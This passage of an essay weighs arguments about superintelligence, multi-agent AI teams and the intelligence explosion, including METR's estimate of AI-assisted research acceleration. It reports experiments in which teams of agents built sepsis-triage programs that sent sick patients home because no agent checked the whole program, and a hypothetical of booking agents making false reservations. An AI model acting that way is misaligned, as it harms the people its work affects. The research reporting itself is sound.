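Human groups benefit from having members who know different things and make different mistakes, but the voices in a model's reasoning all come from one network trained on one set of data. If removing one voice took away something the others couldn't supply, that would be good evidence of several perspectives, but the experiments did not test this.

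Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a model's written reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. They point out that some theories of the mind blur the distinction. Vygotsky's child who tells herself to find the corners of the jigsaw has taken over her father's part of a conversation, but she is still one child. Evans and colleagues are less cautious, writing that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard problems, as is the newsletter Import AI (2026), which took the result as a sign that language models "are becoming alive". The disagreement doesn't affect a definition of superintelligence based on performance, because a correct answer gets the same score whether one mind or several produced it.

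### When many agents meet

Separate agents are a better test of whether intelligence grows through interaction with others. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, expect societies of agents to become more intelligent by interacting, as people do. *Superminds Test* examined this on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million members. The researchers added their own agents, which looked like ordinary members but posted test questions and recorded the replies. They would have counted the society as collectively intelligent if it had outperformed its best member working alone.

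The hardest task used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Agents ignored 98.4 per cent of them and posted a correct answer to only 0.19 per cent. Two leading models working alone answered 7.0 and 15.7 per cent correctly. Most of this difference comes from the questions the agents ignored, so it is little evidence of how well they reason. On the 35 questions that received comments, the society found four correct answers, while the two models alone found five and seven. The model that found five got only three when it answered the same questions again for another part of the study, so differences this small mean very little.

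An easier task scattered the facts needed for a school arithmetic problem across several comments. Agents ignored 93 of the 103 problems, but 11 of the 12 replies that attempted a solution were right. In another task, they only had to continue a sequence of numbers, and 35 of 50 posts got no reply. MoltBook is therefore good evidence that many capable agents don't automatically become a clever group, but poor evidence about what they could do together if they had a reason to try.

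Teams with an assigned job at least focus on it, but adding members may still make them perform worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) contrasts fixed questions, such as short programming exercises, with tasks where agents have to act, see what happens and act again. On fixed questions, results can improve steadily as a team grows. On the other tasks, teams face what the paper calls a "coordination tax". Each agent has to condense what it knows into messages, which lose some detail, and one agent's mistake can spread to the rest.

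*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) summarises the earlier paper's result, from 260 configurations, as a loss of accuracy on tasks whose steps must be done in order. Its own experiments concern agents that work for different people. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers each have an agent, and the agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent handling everybody's requests achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they couldn't. Many of the separate agents did nothing. With another model, Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

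Direct messages between agents did not always help. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents had to find urgent appointments for their patients and rebook the people they displaced. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81 per cent of the time without direct messages and about 70 per cent with them, perhaps because shared patient notes already contained what the agents needed to know. In a third setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, special requests nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late to be included, because that agent had already started its final step.

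Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to use information from any caller, and to complete a booking before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. A single agent succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time, but it did not have these instructions, so comparing it with the improved teams is unfair. Still, the same model can form a team that is clearly worse than one agent or, with three more instructions, a very good one, and human groups can vary in the same way.

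### Why nobody checked

A team can also make different choices than its members would make alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight programmers. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

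It was impossible to meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed the program to treat only 14. Treating the 27 needed for the safety goal would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured how agents chose between lives and money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's.

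Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in human bystanders. Each programmer finished its own part, and often no agent ran the complete program to see which patients it would send home. When an agent did notice a problem, it was more likely to leave it for someone else. Across the models, the safety gap between teams and single agents was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 after controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This statistical analysis can't prove the cause, but an experiment supports the explanation. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system helped considerably, and adding a written safety specification worked best. Group chats and mutual reviews were unreliable.

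In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. Testing the model alone, or testing a team only on news articles, would not have predicted the sepsis result. All the models came from one company, so other companies' models may behave differently. But the result is a problem for any safety test that treats intelligence as a property of a single model when people will use that model in teams of agents.

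### Two very long proofs

Directed teams have also completed large, difficult projects. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, and mathematicians expected that translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, would take years. Dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of code and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

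The early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, had built with other researchers. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements that people and agents can work on in parallel. An agent could see which statements still needed a proof, choose one, and build on what others had finished. People guided the mathematics only with occasional remarks such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

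A month later, the company Axiom Math finished a larger project. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite systems of symmetries. About 100 mathematicians had produced the original proof, which covers some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff spent 24 days directing dozens of agents, who produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the agents started from a blueprint of the argument. The project also exposed a problem in one published argument, and the new proof takes a different route to avoid it.

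Unlike MoltBook, these teams had a common goal, a shared record of progress and an automatic check on every contribution. The shared record served the agents as the log and chart served the *Palau*'s navigators. Lean also rejected false steps before any agent could build on them, so one agent's mistake could not spread far.

The agents were also following proofs that people had already found. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Teams of agents can do more than formalise existing proofs, though. Paliskara and colleagues note that OpenAI used many agents working together to reach a new result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

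### One agent or many

Bostrom already counts collectives as a form of superintelligence, so his account would still hold if the next growth in intelligence came from groups. Evans and colleagues have a good argument against people who imagine only a single mind, but it is weaker against the concept of superintelligence itself, because a large group of AI agents could greatly outperform every existing human organisation.

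It is also unclear whether the successful teams were societies. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem were copies of one model, with one goal and a shared record of their work. If there were fifty of them, a single copy doing the jobs one after another, with perfect notes, might have finished in about 550 days. On this description the team added speed, which makes it closer to Bostrom's speed superintelligence than to a society of different minds.

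Copies of a model can resemble a single agent even when they work separately. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents sent requests to two services, A and B. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. When all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, agents in each of one model's groups made almost identical choices. Seventeen of the 24 groups sent every request to A and finished six jobs, while the other seven sent almost none to A and finished at most four. When the researchers redistributed the same numbers so that each agent in a group saw a different one, nine groups finished all eight jobs. The total number of requests to A across all groups barely changed, but the split between A and B within each group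 did.

Similar mistakes also limit what a group gains by pooling opinions. If $n$ agents each estimate a quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and any two agents' errors correlate at $\rho$, then averaging their answers is as good as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), a thousand agents are worth about two independent ones. This does not limit how much work a thousand agents can divide among themselves. It limits how well they can correct one another when nothing like Lean is there to do it.

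Correlated errors matter for the political part of the plural argument. Evans and colleagues say that picturing superintelligence as a single mind leads to "policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist". They would put more effort into institutions in which AI systems check one another. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring program, and digital courts might assign agents the roles of judge and attorney. They write that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill its role. The sepsis experiment partly supports this, because making one copy responsible for safety changed what a team of otherwise identical agents produced. But if the auditor and the hiring program run on the same model, they may miss the same problems. Such institutions would need agents that differ in training or information as well as in role.

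Their proposals would be useful even if a single dominant system appeared. Preventive laws would still have a purpose in a future with many AI systems, because a company of a million agents could be as dangerous as one very capable model. The choice of policy depends more on what an AI system can do, and on who controls it, than on how many minds it contains.

### Training for a world that doesn't react

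In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to the single mind. They argue that developers mostly train and test AI against a world that doesn't respond to it. The training text and benchmarks are fixed, and people and other machines appear only as things to predict. A system can become extremely good at solving problems in such a world and still make matters worse in the real one, where others adapt to what it does.

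Their main example is restaurant booking. Suppose that one diner in ten doesn't turn up, so a restaurant with 100 seats accepts about 110 bookings (the figures here are invented). A booking agent trained under these conditions might learn to reserve two places for every customer and drop one at the last minute. Once every customer has such an agent, half of all bookings are false, so restaurants accept 200 and a confirmed booking no longer guarantees a seat. Each agent does what its developer trained it to do, but the customers are worse off.

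In the usual mathematical model of learning, the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$ is fixed at $P(s' \mid s,a)$. Trivedi and colleagues replace it with $P_\pi(s' \mid s,a)$, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so the probabilities depend on how others respond to that policy. The more aggressively an agent exploits an old pattern in others' behaviour, the more reason they have to change, and the sooner the pattern disappears.

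One reply is that a real superintelligence would predict how people respond to its deployment. Trivedi and colleagues imagine, as an extreme case, a system that can anticipate everything except that response. Most people could guess that restaurants would start to overbook, so a system that couldn't would hardly exceed humans in "virtually all domains". Trivedi and colleagues say they are setting such definitions aside to look at training methods, but then their title refers to something narrower than what most people mean by superintelligence.

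But foresight doesn't remove the problem. Every booking agent might predict the outcome exactly and still carry on, because the first to stop would lose its customers' seats. Someone has to change the rules, for example by charging a deposit for each booking. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" for the process by which a society arrives at such arrangements. Paliskara and colleagues' results suggest that today's models can cooperate much better when given a few clear instructions, which is some evidence that they aren't fundamentally incapable of it. But in those experiments one person could write the rules for every agent, and nobody can do that for booking systems with rival owners.

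If Trivedi and colleagues are right about adaptation, an AI's performance at many tasks depends partly on which other agents are in use. The only booking agent in a city might get its customers a table at any restaurant they liked, but if ten thousand copies were in use, each might do no better than a customer who phones the restaurant. A test of whether the agent greatly exceeds people at making bookings would therefore have to specify the other agents, and the result could change when a competitor releases a new one.

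## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow through a whole society of people and agents. Good had something narrower in mind in 1965, a line of machines in which each designs a better successor. His argument is only a few lines long, but it contains several steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
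2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at designing machines.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same goes for that machine and its successors, so machines leave human intelligence far behind.

The move from step 3 to step 4 needs another premise. A coach may be better than anyone else at training chess players and still never train one who can beat her. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) adds the premise that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. Since that machine designs better than people do, it can design something better than people's best machine, and therefore better than itself.

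But thousands of people design an advanced AI together, using chips and software that other companies supply. A machine could surpass "any man however clever" and still be a worse designer than the organisation that built it. Step 4 follows only if the machine is a better designer than the whole organisation, which is a much higher threshold than the one in Good's definition.

### Chalmers's version

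Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. He suggests defining AI++ as being as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI before long, AI will lead to AI+ soon after, and AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Good, by comparison, predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

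Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its abilities, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest in building a successor.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people produce the first AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the method to get cleverer and cleverer children. Copying a human brain in software has a similar limit, because making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects machine learning to be different, since developers can keep improving a learning method after it reaches human level.

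The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that a system's skill at designing other intelligent systems always grows in proportion to its own intelligence. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, it can design one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument, but he offers little evidence for it. He mainly points to Alan Turing, who designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance, even though he thinks Turing's ability as a designer was not so far above average.

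Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and can't show that the thesis would hold through many generations of machines. Thorstad also notes that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design such a machine, so intelligence and design ability are different things.

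### An explosion without general intelligence

Chalmers has a good answer to the second of these objections, because he also gives a version of the argument that does without intelligence altogether. It needs only a capacity G, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. He makes three assumptions:

- People can create a system with more G than they have themselves.
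- A system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G.
- A large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

If the first new system has $\delta$ times as much G as its creators, the next has at least $\delta$ times as much as the first, and after $n$ generations G is at least $\delta^n$ times the human level. With $\delta$ at 1.1, G grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If G has to grow a thousandfold for H to grow a hundredfold, that growth in H takes 73 generations.

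This argument improves on Good's because it needs only one self-amplifying ability, so someone who thinks intelligence is a collection of unrelated abilities can't dismiss it on that ground. The table shows what happens to the five assumptions usually made about superintelligence.

| Assumption | In Good's argument | In Chalmers's version with G and H |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is one quantity | Needed to call each machine better than the last | Dropped for intelligence, kept for G |
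| It belongs to individuals | Enters with "any man however clever" | Not needed, since a company could have G |
| The scale runs far past the human range | Needed for repeated improvement | Kept for G and H |
| It is separate from surroundings and goals | Taken for granted | Partly replaced by the condition about defeaters |
| More of it brings power and faster self-improvement | Self-improvement follows from skill at design | Split into two separate premises about G and H |

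The last row matters most in practice, because an explosion in programming ability would matter little if it brought no other abilities with it. Chalmers admits that the link between G and other capacities is an open question, and that a link to doing science may be more plausible than a link to being happy. He adds that the link can be indirect, since a brilliant but unhappy programmer might still be able to create happy systems. In Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where developers pay for each ability separately, progress in programming would not automatically bring progress in diplomacy or medicine, but it might do so indirectly if better programmers made every other ability cheaper to develop.

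### When growth explodes and when it levels off

Suppose that people have 100 units of design ability, that the first machine to surpass them has 110, and that each later gain is a fixed multiple $r$ of the one before. After $n$ generations the total is

$$100 + 10\,\frac{r^n-1}{r-1}.$$

The table compares a multiple of 1.2 with a multiple of 0.8 (all these figures are invented).

| Generation | $r = 1.2$ | $r = 0.8$ |
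|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 122 | 118 |
| 3 | 136 | 124 |
| 10 | 360 | 145 |
| 20 | 1,967 | 149 |
| 30 | 11,919 | 150 |

The total grows without limit if the multiple r is above 1, but never passes $100 + 10/(1-r)$, which is 150 here, if r is below 1. Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds to a multiple of at least 1.1, because a steady 10 per cent improvement means gains of 10, then 11, then 12.1. The two columns are hard to tell apart at first, so a few generations of rapid progress are weak evidence about which one describes our situation.

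Levelling off does not rule out superintelligence either. At a multiple of 0.99, the total eventually levels off at 1,100, eleven times the human figure. Whether that "greatly exceeds" human ability depends on how much ability each unit represents.

A deeper problem is that the argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, each gain is 1.1 times the previous one, but on a logarithmic scale all the gains are equal. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He asks only for a measure that fits our ordinary sense of "far more intelligent", which is reasonable but leaves the size of the explosion partly to intuition.

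The table also counts generations, not years. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined machines that double computing speed after two years of work, then after one year, then after six months, because each doubling speeds up the design of the next. The times total less than four years, however many doublings there are. But if each generation is 1.2 times as intelligent as the last and also takes 1.2 times as long to design, intelligence rises by the same amount every year and there is no explosion.

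### Diminishing returns

Thorstad thinks the multiple will fall below 1 because good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold. Thorstad stresses that the difficulty comes from the problems and not from the people working on them, so replacing the people with machines wouldn't remove it.

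He is surely right that the problems get harder, but the chip example can also support the other side. Chips kept improving exponentially for four decades because companies put ever more people and money into research. An eighteenfold fall in research productivity over 43 years means research effort had to double about every ten years to keep up. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, while a company can double its number of AI researchers by buying more computers. The outcome therefore depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

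Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If machines can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the other tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. AI research needs chips and electricity as well as ideas, and a factory takes years to build no matter how intelligent its designer is.

He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in the ratings of chess and Go programs. This again depends on the scale used to measure performance. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above about a hundred times as much, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

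Thorstad disputes the claim that machine intelligence will keep growing until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He calculates that a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubled every two years. He allows that research might take us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. A jump might be enough to meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, even if it fell short of Chalmers's, which requires a machine to be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

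### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

In his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet argued that a mind can't become arbitrarily intelligent just by improving its brain, because intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he wrote. He also argued that people with extremely high IQs don't have extraordinary power over the world, as they would if brains were what held us back.

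Chollet's other main point is that no individual could design an AI, but civilisation can, with its books, computers and billions of people. A future AI would be one more contributor to that process. Civilisation has been improving its own ability to solve problems for thousands of years, and he thinks scientific progress has stayed roughly linear because each field gets harder and researchers find it harder to coordinate. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar argument in 2021. *Until Its Time Comes* quotes his view that recursive self-improvement happens to civilisation as a whole, not to individuals.

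Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped to found. He repeatedly asks why an argument would not also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. For example, a chimpanzee's intelligence also depends on its surroundings, but that did not stop humans from becoming capable enough to walk on the moon.

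He also replies that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot of it. Go players rely on a long human tradition, but the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. As for people with very high IQs, the mathematician John von Neumann did not have a brain a hundred times larger or a million times faster than normal, so his limited power over the world is weak evidence about a machine with those advantages.

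The point about von Neumann is convincing, because the differences among people are small compared with those engineers might create. The chimpanzee comparison is a reason to doubt the word "impossible" in Chollet's title, but it can't show that an explosion is likely or would be fast. Humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees largely through cumulative culture, which is the kind of process Chollet had in mind.

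AlphaGo Zero is also an unusually favourable example, because it could play millions of games on a computer programmed with the rules and able to determine who won. Finding out whether a new AI design is any good requires training and testing the AI, which takes a great deal of time and hardware. Yudkowsky accepts that this slows progress. He guesses that making AI researchers a thousand times faster, without speeding up their experiments, might make progress only fifty times faster, which would still be a very large increase.

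He cites Kasparov's victory over the World team, in which one person beat thousands, as evidence that people combine their intelligence inefficiently. However, the World team chose its moves by public vote. A company that builds AI divides the work among specialists who test their parts, so it is much harder for a single machine to outperform than a crowd of voters.

Chollet has since offered a different reason to expect a limit. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where each improvement matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. The comparison makes sense if intelligence is efficiency, since nobody can learn from less information than a problem requires. But it doesn't show that people are already close to the limit, and a perfectly efficient learner with a thousand times our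 memory and speed could still do far more than we can.

### Hanson on many small contributions

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that machines may transform the economy but doubts that one machine or one team would get far ahead of everyone else. He and Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in 2008. Hanson thinks most progress comes from many small improvements, which people in different industries make, trade and copy. A better tool for making tools helps everyone who can get it, including its inventor's rivals.

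He imagines a start-up that asks for investment because its tools will improve one another so quickly that it will soon take over much of the world economy. Most investors would dismiss the pitch. His real example is Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose laboratory set out in the 1960s to build tools that would make it better at building tools. The tools were excellent and spread through the computer industry, but the laboratory did not take over anything. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools left their users' brains unchanged, while an AI could improve the system that does its thinking.

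The evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. This fits Hanson's picture, because such a short lead leaves little time to pull away. But a four-month lead matters more if progress speeds up, and companies try hard to keep their discoveries secret.

### Intelligence and goals

An explosion also requires machines to build better machines, whether because they want to or because someone tells them to. Good's sentence about the "last invention", as reprinted on the e-book site Bookmate, ends with a condition that Chalmers leaves out when quoting it, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. People might decide not to build AI+, or an AI+ might realise that creating a cleverer successor is not in its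 interests.

People who fear superintelligence usually rely on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that a system with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. On this view, a highly intelligent machine could have making paper clips as its only final goal.

In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the case for catastrophic risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine needs general intelligence, the kind people have, to surpass humans in everything, and that includes thinking about whether one's goals are worth pursuing. But intelligence can plausibly be separated from goals only if it is instrumental, meaning skill at reaching whatever goal one has. A machine with general intelligence might ask why it should make paper clips, and one that could never ask this might not surpass people in everything, because it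 would lack something they have.

One answer is that it is possible to think about a question without being moved by the answer. A con artist may understand why fraud is wrong and use that understanding to pick his victims. Similarly, a machine could be better than any philosopher at explaining what is worth doing and still do something else. Thorstad raises the possibility that more intelligence would bring better moral reasoning, but notes that better reasoning would change a machine's behaviour only if the machine also had suitable moral motives.

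Another answer uses Chalmers's capacities. If G is skill at designing AI and H is skill at getting what one wants in a world full of people, both are instrumental, so the argument can use the same sense of intelligence throughout. The defender then has to show that a machine could outwit people without being able to rethink its goals. This is plausible for fraud or hacking but less obvious for running a country.

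These answers show that a machine can have both great ability and bad goals, but not how often that would happen, which depends on how developers train the machines.

### AI research that uses AI

Researchers can now measure some of what Good could only speculate about in 1965. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

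The main evidence is a version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The distances on such an index depend on how researchers construct it, so whether progress is "twice as fast" also depends on their choices.

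Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. If the contributions of AI and other factors simply add up, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old rate without that help. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

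Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. If Anthropic is right, its discoveries would spread as Hanson expects unless it kept them secret.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that on a simple extrapolation the findings suggest full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. The acceleration is what we would expect early in an explosion, but one doubling of the rate isn't enough to tell whether later gains will keep growing. In the invented example with a multiple of 1.2, gains double in about four generations, but a one-off improvement in tools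 could also double them.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures showing that the company's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models. If we assume, very generously, that agents did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go about 1.85 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly, including the parts they now do badly.

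OpenAI's percentages describe an agent working on assigned tasks, which makes it more like a very capable tool or a junior employee than Good's machine. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's current system as a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. METR's estimate instead describes an organisation, Anthropic, with its staff, computers and models, so neither source measures a single mind redesigning itself.

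So far, a larger system of people and tools does the improving, as Chollet says, but a doubling of the rate in about a year doesn't look like the linear progress he predicted. Chalmers's version of the argument can accommodate both facts, because G could be a company's ability to build AI. An explosion would still require the company's gains to keep growing from one generation of models to the next, and its people could decide to stop.

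## Google DeepMind's 2026 definition of superintelligence

METR's estimate shows how fast one company is improving its models, but not how close they are to superintelligence, which depends on how superintelligence is defined. Google DeepMind's June 2026 report gives the most explicit definition so far. In it, Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks people care about. A system that matched human experts in every field without surpassing them would fall between the two.

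The DeepMind report backs this up with the Legg–Hutter score, a mathematical measure of intelligence named after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both worked on the report. It uses the score to treat machine intelligence as a continuum on which superintelligence lies far above AGI, without having to locate the exact boundary between them. It does not use the score literally or set a threshold on it.

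### The Legg–Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and responds with actions, such as a program or a person at a keyboard. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with, and it also sends the agent a reward, a number that reflects how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, but a good agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

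An agent's score is a weighted sum of its results in every environment that a computer program could describe:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment and $E$ is the set of all environments. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the score.

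The environments can't all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor. One can doubt it, because a reason to prefer simple explanations isn't obviously a reason to give simple tasks more weight.

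An agent needs breadth to score well, so Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess, would score below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the best expected result. Some of those environments contain other agents that adapt to what AIXI does. Genewein and colleagues therefore deny that aiming for a high score would, in principle, produce the "solipsistic" superintelligence that Trivedi and colleagues warn about, though they agree that avoiding it in practice will take careful training.

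Nobody can calculate the score, because no general method can calculate $K$. To show that a program is the shortest description of an environment, one has to rule out every shorter program. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing an agent on a sample of environments, but they present their formula as a definition, not a practical test. They also don't know where a person would fall on the scale, so it isn't much help in deciding what is superhuman. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input, so they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

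The score also depends very little on how well an agent does any particular job. A single environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, which is a decimal point followed by about 300 zeros. Running a hospital would take far more than 1,000 bits to describe, so doing it well would add practically nothing to an agent's score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly argues that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI lacks the knowledge of our world that Google's driving system starts with. Genewein and colleagues think a fairer comparison would first give AIXI the same training data, but they accept that a more specialised program might still do better on a particular set of tests.

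### When the weights change

$K$ depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, much as a recipe's length depends on its language. Suppose there are only two environments. On one reference machine, their shortest descriptions are 2 and 3 bits long, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. On another machine, the lengths are swapped, so the weights are too. The table shows the results for three invented agents.

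| Agent | First environment | Second environment | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2125 | 0.275 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.1875 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.319 | 0.3375 |

With the first weights, B leads A by 0.225 to 0.2125. With the second, A leads B by 0.275 to 0.1875, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple. Any reference machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes the length of a description by at most the length of that program. But even a short translation program can change the weights a lot, because a 20-bit change in length multiplies or divides a weight by about a million.

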